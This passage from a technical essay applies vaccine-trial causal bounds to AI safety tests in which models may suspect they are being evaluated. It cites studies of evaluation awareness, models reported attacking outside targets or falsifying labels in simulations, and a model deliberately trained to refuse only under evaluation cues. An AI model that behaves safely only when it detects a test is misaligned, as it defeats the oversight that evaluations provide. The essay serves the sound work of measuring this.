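A formula covers both cases. Suppose that the bad outcome is k times as common with the belief as without it, for both values of A. Let b₀ be the share of placebo recipients, or of the earlier checkpoint's runs, with B = 1, and let b₁ be the same share for the vaccine arm or the later checkpoint. If there are no hidden common causes, then

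1 − R(-1) = [1 − R(0)] × [1 − b₁(1 − k)] / [1 − b₀(1 − k)]

For a vaccine, VE replaces R. With a true efficacy of 65%, k = 2, b₀ = 0.5 and b₁ = 1, the formula gives the same 53% as the earlier example of broken blinding.

Suppose that suspecting a test halves a model's unsafe rate (k = 0.5), and that suspicion rises from 20% of runs to 60%, as in the log test. The last factor is then 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. Training that had no direct effect would appear to cut unsafe acts by 22%.

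A model's belief that it is being tested may not shift its safety scores in the expected direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may decide that nothing it does there can hurt anyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a measure of how readily the model takes severely harmful actions after concluding that its situation isn't real.

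The UK's AI Security Institute faced the same question when it tested Astra for OpenAI, using simulated hacking exercises that seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, k is greater than 1 in this test, and the unsafe rate overstates how often it would attack on a real network.

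### How suspicion changes during training

Blinding fails in a safety test if training changes how often the model suspects it is being tested. The most detailed measurements of this come from OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developer publishes checkpoints from every stage of training. Heidari and colleagues credit the measurements to Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), who gave each checkpoint the same 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, eight times each. Another model then flagged the runs in which the checkpoint raised the possibility of a test in its written reasoning.

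Suspicion was very rare during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Even at the end of that stage, only about 1.2% of the reasoning texts mentioned a test.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, raised the rate substantially. The examples probably explain much of this increase. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the examples, and 21% of its responses to a sample of 6,735 safety prompts mentioned a possible test. OLMo seems to have learned to do the same by imitation, much as S in the table describes.

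Mentions of testing fell sharply in the next stage, preference training, where the model sees pairs of responses and learns to favour the better one. This drop is harder to explain, because on the same prompts 8% of the preferred responses mentioned a test and only 1.6% of the rejected ones did, so the training should have made such mentions more common. Bharadwaj and Kirk point out that 8% is still well below the 21% of the previous stage, so the model mostly learned from responses that didn't mention a test. That explanation looks incomplete, because preference training works on the difference between the two responses in a pair.

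The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward for answers that can be checked automatically. Over ten checkpoints from this stage, mentions of testing rose about 1.5-fold on average across the five benchmarks. On Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, they rose 2- to 2.5-fold, though from the lowest starting level. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) had already found that the rate roughly doubled from OLMo 3 to OLMo 3.1, which differs only in having had about three more weeks of this training. The model's responses during this stage aren't public, so nobody has traced where the increase came from.

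These counts are an uncertain measure of how often the model suspected a developer's evaluation, because some of the flagged passages are about whether a user is probing the AI's limits. OLMo's training also differs from that of the leading commercial models.

Anthropic found a different pattern in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic measured "grader awareness", meaning reasoning about whatever will score the model's work, in tasks whose prompts didn't mention a grader. This reasoning already appeared in most of the long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning. Its rate then stayed roughly constant when Anthropic separated coding from other tasks and long attempts from short ones. In the training tasks meant to improve the model's values and conduct, the rate ended at about 5%. OpenAI reports that similar reasoning rose slightly during Astra's training, though the change varied between datasets.

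Much of the training that raised suspicion was aimed at capabilities rather than safety. The last stage of OLMo's training rewarded correct answers, and Heidari and colleagues cite a large increase in another model's suspicion after reinforcement learning aimed purely at capabilities. If a developer compares the finished model with a checkpoint from before its capability training, some of the fall in its unsafe rate may come from suspicion the model acquired while learning to code, and the developer could easily credit that part of the fall to safety training.

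There is less evidence about safety training itself. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that training OpenAI's o3 model not to scheme (pursue goals covertly) raised its awareness of tests from 2.3% to 4.5%. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment in which models were trained on artificial documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on benchmarks without ever mentioning a test. In that case, training improved the score but did not show up in the measure that Bharadwaj and Kirk used.

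### What system cards report across releases

Developers now publish figures on test awareness for most major releases, and these have generally risen, with some reversals. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for other companies, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment evaluation in 14% of samples. According to Forkast, a trade publication, Apollo later found such awareness in 43% of samples from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint but 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the figure was 41.1% at the "xhigh" reasoning effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting.

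These numbers depend on the tests and settings as well as on the model, so they are not directly comparable. For example, the Astra card gives 27.7% for GPT-5.5, not 43%.

The trend across Anthropic's releases has also been uneven. Anthropic's own measure of remarks about testing improved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's warning that the newer model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic reported significantly more remarks about testing from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour so far. Mythos 5.1 made such remarks at a similar rate to its predecessors.

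A model may remark on being tested more often without being more suspicious. *Evaluation Awareness* describes a rise of about 30% in such remarks from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic attributed mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrased them. If a model mentions testing as part of a refusal, the outcome being measured is producing the apparent belief. The vaccine methods guard against the same problem by requiring participants to guess which treatment they received before any infections occur.

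For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts showed the model treating the situation as a test in a way that shaped a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect on those choices. In the framework's terms, Anthropic measured B but did not estimate k.

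The formula above gives a rough idea of how much these increases could matter. Setting R(0) and k to zero describes the worst case for a developer: training does nothing directly, and a model that suspects a test never misbehaves. The apparent reduction in unsafe acts is then 1 − (1 − b₁)/(1 − b₀):

| Comparison | Awareness before and after | Apparent reduction from suspicion alone |
|---|---|---|
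| o3, before and after anti-scheming training | 2.3% → 4.5% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, simulated coding work | 2.8% → 9.6% | 7% |
| Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic's audit | 35% → 43% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 and Astra, Apollo's tests | 27.7% → 41.1% | 19% |

By this calculation, suspicion of being tested explains little of Astra's improvement in the simulated coding work, where serious flags fell by 53%. OpenAI checked this by keeping only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, and the reduction was similar, at about 57%.

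Both calculations count only the suspicion that the models expressed and assume that suspicious runs would otherwise have been like the rest. The second assumption matters a lot when unsafe acts are rare. Astra expressed suspicion of a test in about 5,200 of the coding runs. If 1% of those would have received a serious flag without the suspicion, its total could rise from 34 to as many as 86, more than Sol's 73. One percent is about 16 times Astra's overall rate, so this would require suspicion to arise mainly in the tasks where the model is most prone to unsafe acts.

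Apollo's results for Astra show why that possibility is hard to dismiss. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra's rate was more than 99% lower, a much larger reduction than any in the table. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model so often mentioned being tested and the testing period was short.

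## When does the assumption of no hidden common cause fail for a trained model?

Both ways of checking Astra's improvement assumed that runs in which the model suspects a test would have gone like the other runs if it had not suspected one. If this is false, comparing the two groups can make suspicion appear to have a large effect on behaviour even when it has none.

Suppose a checkpoint attempts 1,000 runs. Half use blatant prompts, such as a crude request for a weapon in the style of a well-known benchmark. The other half use subtle prompts, which hide the harmful request in realistic paperwork. The model suspects a test in 80% of the blatant runs and 20% of the subtle ones. Whether or not it suspects a test, it acts unsafely in 2% of the blatant runs and 20% of the subtle ones.

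| Prompts | Unsafe when suspecting a test | Unsafe when not suspecting |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant (500 runs) | 8 of 400 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Subtle (500 runs) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All 1,000 runs | 28 of 500 (5.6%) | 82 of 500 (16.4%) |

The kind of prompt drives both the model's suspicion and its behaviour, as personality can drive both in a vaccine trial participant. This is why the bottom row makes it look as if suspicion prevents two thirds of unsafe acts.

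The same error affects estimates of what training does. Suppose that training teaches the model to recognise every blatant prompt as a test and changes nothing else. Both checkpoints then act unsafely in 110 of 1,000 runs, so the true R(0) is zero. But the later checkpoint's 400 unsuspecting runs all have subtle prompts, and 80 of them (20%) are unsafe. The simple formula from the vaccine trials therefore estimates R(0) as 1 − 20/16.4 = −22%, and harmless training appears to have made the model less safe.

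### Prompts that look like tests

Real benchmarks have the same weakness, because crude requests are often both easier to recognize as tests and more reasonable to refuse. Researchers who tracked OLMo 3's suspicion through training expected this to inflate the measured effect in any comparison across prompts. They therefore used only the Fortress questions on which a checkpoint sometimes mentioned a test and sometimes didn't, and compared refusal rates between the two sets of answers to the same question.

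The gap in refusals varied a lot from one checkpoint to the next. It seemed to widen during reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect. Small samples probably explain some of this variation, since the researchers ran each question only eight times per checkpoint. If a question arouses suspicion in 5% of runs, the chance that at least one of eight runs shows suspicion is about one in three.

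A later experiment used far more runs. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 Fortress prompts, chosen because they aroused the most suspicion. They also sorted the suspicious runs by what the model thought the user was testing. In some, it wrote that the user was testing its capabilities, such as following instructions, and in others its safety, such as whether it would refuse.

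| What the reasoning mentions | Refusals, all runs pooled | Refusals, each prompt weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| A test of capabilities | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| A test of safety | 79.8% | 73.6% |

The gap between the first and last rows shrinks from 45 percentage points to 35 when every prompt counts equally, so part of the pooled gap came from differences in which prompts supplied the runs. The 35-point gap may still be too large, because the two averages cover slightly different prompts. All 55 prompts produced runs with no mention of a test, but only 49 produced runs that mentioned a test of safety alone.

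In these cases the hidden cause raises suspicion and lowers the unsafe rate. A tester who is willing to assume the cause works in this direction can narrow the range of possible effects. But a hidden cause can also raise both suspicion and the unsafe rate. For example, an elaborate scenario that gives an agent an unusually tempting chance to cheat may make it more likely to cheat and also more suspicious, because such a tempting chance looks contrived.

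### Reasoning that shapes both the belief and the act

Comparing runs of the same prompt removes every common cause in the prompt. The remaining differences come from sampling. A language model normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from weighted options, and each choice affects later ones, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge.

A single sentence the model writes can influence both its belief that it is being tested and its behaviour. If it happens to write that a request reads like instructions for a weapon, it becomes more likely to consider whether it is being tested. It also becomes more likely to refuse, even if it never considers that possibility.

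The model may also make its decision before it considers whether it is being tested, which is the reverse of the order the analysis assumes. Suppose a model decides to refuse in 600 runs and to comply in 400, and only then comments on the request. It mentions a possible test in half of the runs where it refuses and a tenth of those where it complies. Of the 340 runs that mention a test, 40 are unsafe (12%), compared with 360 of the other 660 (55%). The belief did not cause this difference, because the model had already made its decision. Recording the belief early, as in a vaccine trial, may not help, because a model may settle on its answer before it writes anything about a test.

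Experiments that edit the reasoning can separate some of these possibilities. For each of 52 prompts, Zhuang and Aranguri took a run that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence of its reasoning with a short remark about being tested, and had the model continue from there 50 times. The researchers chose the remark, so nothing earlier in the run could have caused it. A remark about a test of the model's ability to refuse produced a refusal rate 21.9 percentage points higher than one about a test of following complex instructions. (The paper's abstract and discussion support this direction, though one passage in its results has the signs reversed.)

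So the words can affect the model's actions, at least in this model. Both remarks also count as B = 1, so the effect of belief depends on what kind of test the model believes it is in.

Removing a remark about a test was harder than adding one. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut the reasoning off just before the remark and let the model continue, it mentioned the same kind of test again in 66% of the continuations. The prompt and the earlier reasoning had apparently already made the model likely to mention a test, and they may also have made it more likely to refuse. By contrast, Aranguri and Bloom had found that in another open model, Kimi K2.5, the remark itself seemed to change the answer.

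Evidence from a wider set of models suggests that they often settle on an answer before they mention the test. When researchers inserted remarks about testing into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, a third of the way through, the answers barely changed on any of four benchmarks. Remarks inserted at the start had larger effects, including a shift of 11 percentage points towards noncommittal answers on political questions. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety, so Zhuang and Aranguri may have picked an unusually responsive model.

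There is also evidence of a common cause inside a network. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* identified neurons, the individual units of a network, whose activity in QwQ-32B was unusually high or low while the model wrote about being tested. Holding those neurons at their average level from the rest of the reasoning almost eliminated mentions of tests and also made refusals less common.

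Holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4% even on questions where the model never mentioned a test, whether or not the neurons were held fixed. Fixing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

The researchers then split the total fall in refusals into three parts. The loss of the sentences about testing accounted for 4–10%, though its true share could be zero. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. Unspoken awareness could explain at most the remaining 39–47%. In this model, the same neurons contribute to both the sentences about testing and the refusals, so their activity is a hidden common cause for anyone who measures belief by reading the reasoning. Comparing runs of the same prompt would not remove it, because the activity changes with the words the model writes in each run.

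### What training builds in

All runs of a checkpoint share the same training, so training alone can't explain why runs in which the model suspects a test differ from runs in which it doesn't. But training can teach the model to respond to the same features of a prompt with both suspicion and caution, and those features are then common causes of both.

A model's ability to recognize tests and its way of responding to harmful requests could easily develop together. Heidari and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations using only OLMo 3's internal activity. The probe worked to some extent before any fine-tuning, improved significantly after supervised fine-tuning, and changed little after that. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches OLMo how to respond to harmful requests. However, the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary conversations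 from real chats, so the probe may have picked up differences in style rather than any notion of being tested.

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides similar evidence. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic identified internal features that became much more prominent during alignment training, and many of them concerned fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic suppressed such features, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Suspicion may have caused the good behaviour, or the same features may support both, as the neurons in QwQ-32B do.

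Donnelly and colleagues deliberately created a link between a model's belief that it is being tested and its behaviour. They generated documents about a fictional series of models, the X100, that print a special marker whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They trained a model on these documents so that it would apply the rule to itself, in some cases after the prompt told it that it was an X100. The trained model then reasoned at length about whether it was being evaluated and whether it should print the marker. Ordinary training data also contains a lot of writing about how AI models behave in tests, so a model could pick up a similar rule without anyone intending it.

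Knowledge of how tests are designed may create a common cause that is harder to see. In the experiment mentioned earlier, training on artificial documents about evaluation design made models score as safer, although the models never mentioned a test. Such a model may have learned that tests tend to contain features such as a contrived dilemma with one tempting option, and may behave cautiously whenever it meets them. If those features also make the model say it suspects a test in some runs, they are a common cause of belief and behaviour.

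Even where they don't, this knowledge can lead testers to overestimate what training achieved. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 20% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test before training and 10% after, but improves only on prompts with the typical features of a test. The testers would correctly calculate an R(0) of 50% for their own prompts, and the improvement would count as a direct effect of training. Real users would see almost no improvement, because their requests mostly lack those features.

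### Adjusting for the prompt can leave nothing to compare

If the prompt, X, is a common cause, one remedy is to adjust for it with the formula that vaccine researchers use for a measured trait such as optimism. This works for the earlier checkpoint in the opening example. Its adjusted unsafe rate would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11% under either belief, so the false effect of suspicion disappears.

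It doesn't work for the later checkpoint, which suspects a test in every blatant run. The formula needs the unsafe rate of blatant runs without suspicion, and there aren't any. The condition that both beliefs must occur now applies to each prompt separately:

0 < Pr(B = 1 | A = a, X = x) < 1 for every prompt x

If the testers drop the blatant prompts, their estimate will cover only the subtle ones. If they keep the blatant prompts and assume nothing about the missing half, the rate without suspicion could be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

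The condition is harder to meet for a model than for people. Two trial participants of the same age and temperament may still guess differently about which treatment they received because one talked to a nurse, and that conversation may be unrelated to their risk of infection. By contrast, a model's belief and its act both come from the same network processing the same input. If the testers set the model to always choose the most likely next word, every run of a prompt should be identical, so the belief doesn't vary between runs. Random sampling adds some variation, but that variation comes through the model's words, which also affect the act.

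Even a large number of runs may not be enough. Zhuang and Aranguri used 55 prompts chosen for arousing suspicion, with 500 runs each. They had to leave three prompts out of the insertion experiment because they couldn't reliably find runs that mentioned a test. They left out another eight when they tried removing the remarks, which required at least five runs about capabilities alone and five about safety alone. A very blatant prompt has the opposite problem, because if the model suspects a test 99.9% of the time, there is a 61% chance that it will suspect one in all 500 runs.

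Testers could adjust for more by holding fixed both the prompt and all the reasoning up to a given word. The choice of the next word then depends only on the text so far, the network and a random number. No hidden factor can influence both that random number and the later behaviour, so comparing continuations from the same point gives an unconfounded estimate of the effect of writing a particular sentence. In an agent task, testers would also have to restore the files and tools to the same state.

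But that is the effect of a sentence, which may contain more than the suspicion. The network's internal state just before the random choice is also identical in every continuation. If that state already contains the belief, the belief doesn't vary, and there is again nothing to compare. Testers have to adjust for enough to remove any common cause, but adjusting for everything also removes the differences in belief that they want to study.

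### A model that is safe only when it detects a test

The extreme case is a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test and badly otherwise. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, built a harmless version from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Each training prompt appeared twice, once after an introduction that signalled an evaluation and once after one that signalled deployment. The model learned to answer "REFUSE" after the evaluation introduction and "COMPLY" after the deployment one. These labels stood in for safe and unsafe behaviour, so the model never had to produce anything harmful.

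After one pass through the training data, the model gave the right label for every new prompt when the introductions were worded as in training. Testers who used only the evaluation introduction would have seen the model refuse every time.

But the switch was fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the introductions while keeping their meaning, only 15.9% of 2,880 outputs had the right label, down from 100%. Two thirds had no valid label. Most of the drop therefore came from outputs that broke the required format, though Santos-Grueiro describes it as uncertainty about which policy is active. The model refused in 458 of 1,440 runs under the reworded evaluation introductions and 501 of 1,440 under the reworded deployment ones, so it no longer told the two apart. It seems to have learned to respond to particular phrases rather than acquired anything like a general belief about being tested.

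The paper also shows formally that if two policies (rules for how a model acts in each situation) act identically in every interaction the test can produce but differ elsewhere, no analysis of the test transcripts can tell them apart. Both policies give every possible transcript the same probability, so collecting more runs does not help.

The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs, including that two such policies exist. The theorem therefore can't show that any real model has the bad one or how likely training is to produce it. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result and that tests remain informative. A test rules out every policy that would have misbehaved during it.

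A second result limits how much the unsafe rate can differ between testing and deployment. Let I be the information, in nats, that everything the model can observe gives about which setting it is in, when the two are equally likely. The unsafe rates can then differ by at most √(2I). If I is 0.02, the difference is at most 20 percentage points, and the model could guess its setting correctly no more than 60% of the time. Once I reaches 0.5, the limit is 100 percentage points, which any two rates satisfy. Tests therefore give some protection even against a model of this kind, but only if they are very realistic.

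Such a model doesn't necessarily have a hidden common cause. If its behaviour depends only on its belief, the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test show exactly how it would act in deployment. But if it always detects the test, there are no such runs.

A hidden common cause appears if the model responds to signs of a test without putting its suspicion into words. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, a kind of code annotation, more often in test-like settings. They resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained, and the model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like settings. In a smaller experiment with another model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

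A tester who relied on the written reasoning would count runs in which the model detects the test but doesn't mention it as unsuspecting. Suppose a model detects the test in 900 of 1,000 runs and always acts safely in those, but mentions the test in only half of them. In the 100 runs where it doesn't detect the test, it acts unsafely half of the time. The 550 runs with no mention of a test then contain 50 unsafe acts, a rate of 9%, while the rate in runs where the model doesn't detect the test is 50%.

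### When the assumption is reasonable

The assumption is easiest to defend when the testers know why the model's belief varied and can argue that the cause didn't affect its behavior in any other way. They could arrange this by randomly varying an incidental detail, such as a placeholder company name, across otherwise identical prompts. If that detail almost entirely determines whether the model suspects a test, and doesn't otherwise change the task, runs with and without that suspicion should be comparable.

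A long agent task can also come close to meeting the assumption. Suppose an agent notices some odd file names near the start and gets a chance to falsify a log much later, in an unrelated part of the work. The testers can record the agent's suspicion well before that chance arises, and the file names give the agent no reason to be honest about the log. Even then, more careful reading in some runs could cause both the suspicion and the honesty, just as long reasoning could in the first log example.

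The assumption is hard to justify for standard benchmarks of harmful requests, because the harmful request itself is usually the sentence that reveals the test, and it is also the model's main reason to refuse.

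## What range remains if hidden common causes are allowed?

Axelrod and colleagues drop the assumption that no hidden factor influences both belief and outcome. Without it, the data no longer determine a single value for the vaccine's own effect, but they still limit it to a range. The same calculation works for a safety test, although the range is often too wide to be of much use.

### Filling in what nobody saw

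The statistician James Robins and the economist Charles Manski independently worked out the first ranges of this kind, in 1989 and 1990. They set each unobservable outcome first to its lowest possible value and then to its highest.

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a hypothetical study that Robins used. Of 2,000 patients with HIV, 1,400 choose to take the drug AZT and 600 do not. In each group 500 die, so the death rate is 36% with the drug and 83% without it. AZT seems to lower the death rate by 48 percentage points, but something hidden may have influenced both the patients' choice and their survival.

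If everyone had taken AZT, the 600 patients who declined it might all have lived or all have died, so total deaths could be anywhere from 500 to 1,100. If nobody had taken it, total deaths could be anywhere from 500 to 1,900. The drug's effect on the death rate therefore lies between a fall of 70 percentage points and a rise of 30.

This range is 100 points wide in any such study. Each patient's outcome is observed either with the drug or without it, so the share of patients missing the first outcome and the share missing the second always add up to 100%. The range also always includes zero, so without more assumptions the study cannot show whether the drug helps or harms.

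*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; first published in 1994) turned the problem into a linear program. Linear programming is a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. It helps most when the data contain extra information that is hard to exploit by hand.

In one invented example, a company mails free samples of a stomach medicine to randomly chosen households. Ulcers are about twice as common among people who take the medicine as among those who don't (50% against 26%). Yet the linear program shows that the medicine lowers the ulcer rate by between 15 and 23 percentage points, whatever hidden factors are at work. The range is this narrow because the samples were mailed at random. An ordinary safety test has no equivalent, since nobody assigns the model's belief.

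### The assumption that remains

As in the earlier framework, Axelrod and colleagues assume that the message affects infection only through belief and that people believe what investigators tell them.

Consider a blinded participant who guesses "placebo". If the investigators had said "you are unvaccinated", this person would have held the same belief, and by assumption nothing else about the message matters. The infection would have turned out the same way. In symbols, for a participant with injection a:

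Y(a,0) = Y(a,-1) if B = 0, and Y(a,1) = Y(a,-1) if B = 1

This claim is much weaker than the simple formula's assumption that people who guess "placebo" can represent everyone else given the same injection. Here each person represents only themselves, so optimism can affect both the guess and the risk of infection by any amount.

Applied to a safety test, the assumption is that a run in which the model believes the work is real would have gone the same way if a message had produced that belief. Axelrod and colleagues show that this only has to hold on average. As a group, the unsuspecting runs need the same unsafe rate whether the belief arose by itself or came from a message. It would be strange to assume this of a single run, because an added line in the prompt changes the text on which every later word depends. Even the assumption about the average could fail if the message implied something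 more, for instance that a mistake would harm a customer.

The method also works when one of the two beliefs never occurs. If a checkpoint suspects a test in every run, the simple formula can't be calculated because there are no runs with the other belief, but the method still gives a range of 0% to 100% for the checkpoint's unsafe rate in deployment.

### Response types

A vaccine trial participant has six potential outcomes, one for each combination of two injections and three messages (including no message). Each outcome is either infection or no infection, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, which statisticians call response types. People of one type, for example, become infected whichever injection they get, unless someone tells them they are vaccinated.

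The assumption about the message removes most of these patterns. For a participant who guesses "placebo", the outcome with no message must match the outcome after "you are unvaccinated". That applies to both injections, so only four outcomes can vary freely and 2⁴ = 16 types remain. For a participant who guesses "vaccine", the outcome with no message must match the one after "you are vaccinated", which again leaves 16. (Axelrod and colleagues apply the match even to the injection that the participant didn't get. This is slightly too strong, because with that injection the participant might have guessed differently. It doesn't affect the ranges, which depend only on outcomes under the injection the participant did get.)

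The unknowns in the linear program are the shares of the 16 types in each of four groups, defined by injection and guess. The shares in a group can't be negative and must add up to one. The shares of the types that become infected without a message must also add up to the infection rate that the investigators observed in that group.

The program maximises or minimises E[Y(a,m)], the infection rate if everyone got injection a and message m. Injections were assigned at random, so the people who got injection a can represent everybody. To calculate the rate, the program adds up the shares of types in that arm that become infected under message m, weighting each belief group by its size.

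Vaccine efficacy is a ratio of two such rates. Because a ratio isn't linear, Axelrod and colleagues find the extremes of the two rates separately. To get the highest possible VE(0), they combine the lowest infection rate with the vaccine and the highest rate with the placebo. These can occur together because the two rates come from different people. As a check, they also maximised and minimised the ratio directly with a more general method and got the same answers.

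### A linear program for one checkpoint

Only two outcomes of each run matter for the unsafe rate of a single checkpoint: what the model would do if it suspected a test, and what it would do if it did not. The resulting program is small enough to solve by inspection, and *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) uses one of the same size as an introductory example.

Suppose that testers get these results from 1,000 runs of each checkpoint:

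| Checkpoint | Runs without suspicion | Unsafe | Runs with suspicion | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| After training | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 | 10 (2%) |

Each run belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Without suspicion | With suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Safe | Safe |
| Safe only under suspicion | Unsafe | Safe |
| Unsafe only under suspicion | Safe | Unsafe |
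| Always unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The testers want to know how many of the trained checkpoint's runs would be unsafe if it never suspected a test. In 500 of the runs it did not suspect a test, and 50 of those were unsafe, so those 50 count directly.

Of the other 500 runs, the 490 that were safe under suspicion are either "always safe" or "safe only under suspicion", and the data don't show how they divide. The 10 unsafe ones are either "always unsafe" or "unsafe only under suspicion". The program gets the largest total by making all 490 "safe only under suspicion" and all 10 "always unsafe", which adds 500 unsafe runs. It gets the smallest by making the 490 "always safe" and the 10 "unsafe only under suspicion", which adds none. The trained model's unsafe rate in deployment is therefore between 5% and 55% (50 to 550 runs in 1,000).

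An assumption about the direction in which suspicion moves behaviour would rule out some of these types and narrow the range.

### The same range without a linear program

The solution suggests a shortcut, which Axelrod and colleagues also derive in an appendix. Split the rate under belief 0 into the part that the data show and the part that they don't:

E[Y(a,0)] = Pr(Y = 1, B = 0) + Pr(B = 1) × (unsafe rate the suspecting runs would have had without suspicion)

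All the probabilities are for checkpoint a. The rate in the last bracket is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to each of those values gives

Pr(Y = 1, B = 0) ≤ E[Y(a,0)] ≤ Pr(Y = 1, B = 0) + Pr(B = 1)

The width of the range is Pr(B = 1), the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. In the example, the width is 20 points before training and 50 points after. Collecting more runs doesn't narrow the range. With 1,000 runs, chance variation adds only about three points of uncertainty at the upper end of the trained model's range.

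These ranges are "sharp", meaning that no method can narrow them without another assumption, since each end fits the data perfectly. The linear program proves this and makes further restrictions easy to add, but here it only fills in the most extreme values that the data permit. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) similarly explains that Balke and Pearl's ranges for trials in which some participants ignore their assignment result from filling in the extremes.

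Combining the extremes from the two arms gives the ranges for vaccine efficacy. Let p₁(y,b) be the share of the vaccine arm with outcome y and belief b, and p₀(y,b) the corresponding share of the placebo arm. For example, p₁(1,0) is the share of vaccinated participants who guessed "placebo" and became infected.

| Quantity | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| VE(0) | 1 − [1 − p₁(0,0)] / p₀(1,0) | 1 − p₁(1,0) / [1 − p₀(0,0)] |
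| VE(1) | 1 − [1 − p₁(0,1)] / p₀(1,1) | 1 − p₁(1,1) / [1 − p₀(0,1)] |
| VE_T | 1 − [1 − p₁(0,1)] / p₀(1,0) | 1 − p₁(1,1) / [1 − p₀(0,0)] |

The term 1 − p₁(0,0) counts everyone in the vaccine arm except those who guessed "placebo" and stayed healthy. It equals the upper end of the range for E[Y(1,0)], because it includes everyone who became infected with that belief and everyone who held the other one. (One of the paper's appendices prints p₀(1,1) where the upper end for VE(0) should have p₁(1,0). The table gives the version that agrees with the derivation.)

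### What the example shows about training

In the example, the unsafe rate falls from 27% to 6%, so the headline reduction is 78%. If no hidden factor influences both suspicion and behaviour, the testers can directly compare the runs in which the model does not suspect a test. The unsafe rate in those runs falls from 30% to 10%, so R(0) is 67%.

If hidden factors may exist, the earlier checkpoint's rate without suspicion lies between 24% and 44%, and the trained checkpoint's rate between 5% and 55%. The extremes for R(0) are then

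1 − 55/24 = −129% and 1 − 5/44 = 89%

Training may have removed almost nine tenths of the unsafe acts that would occur in deployment, or more than doubled them. The change in their rate is between a fall of 39 percentage points and a rise of 31. This range is 70 points wide, which is the sum of the two shares of runs in which the model suspected it was being tested.

The range for R(0) at least limits what training could have done. The effect of suspicion on the trained checkpoint is even less certain. If the checkpoint always suspected a test, its unsafe rate would be between 1% and 51%, so suspicion could lower the rate by as much as 54 points or raise it by as much as 46. This range is 100 points wide, as in the AZT study, and it always includes zero.

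At the lower end of the range for R(0), −129%, all 500 of the trained checkpoint's suspecting runs would have been unsafe without the suspicion, and none of the earlier checkpoint's 200 would have been. The trained model would be noticing the test in nearly every run where it was inclined to misbehave. At the upper end, 89%, none of the trained checkpoint's suspecting runs would have been unsafe without the suspicion, and all of the earlier checkpoint's would have been. Both ends require a hidden factor that matches the model's belief perfectly, and Richardson and colleagues note that analysts might consider such extreme associations unrealistic.

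Testers who find the extremes far-fetched can use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change their conclusion. For training to have had no direct effect, the trained checkpoint's rate would have to be at least 24%, the lowest possible rate for the earlier checkpoint. At least 190 of its 500 suspecting runs, or 38%, would then have been unsafe without suspicion, compared with 10% of its unsuspecting runs. That 38% rises to 50% if the earlier checkpoint's suspecting runs would have behaved like its others. The model's suspicion would therefore have to fall on runs that, without it, would be about four or five times as likely to be unsafe as the rest. That could happen if the most tempting scenarios also look the most contrived, which testers can investigate.

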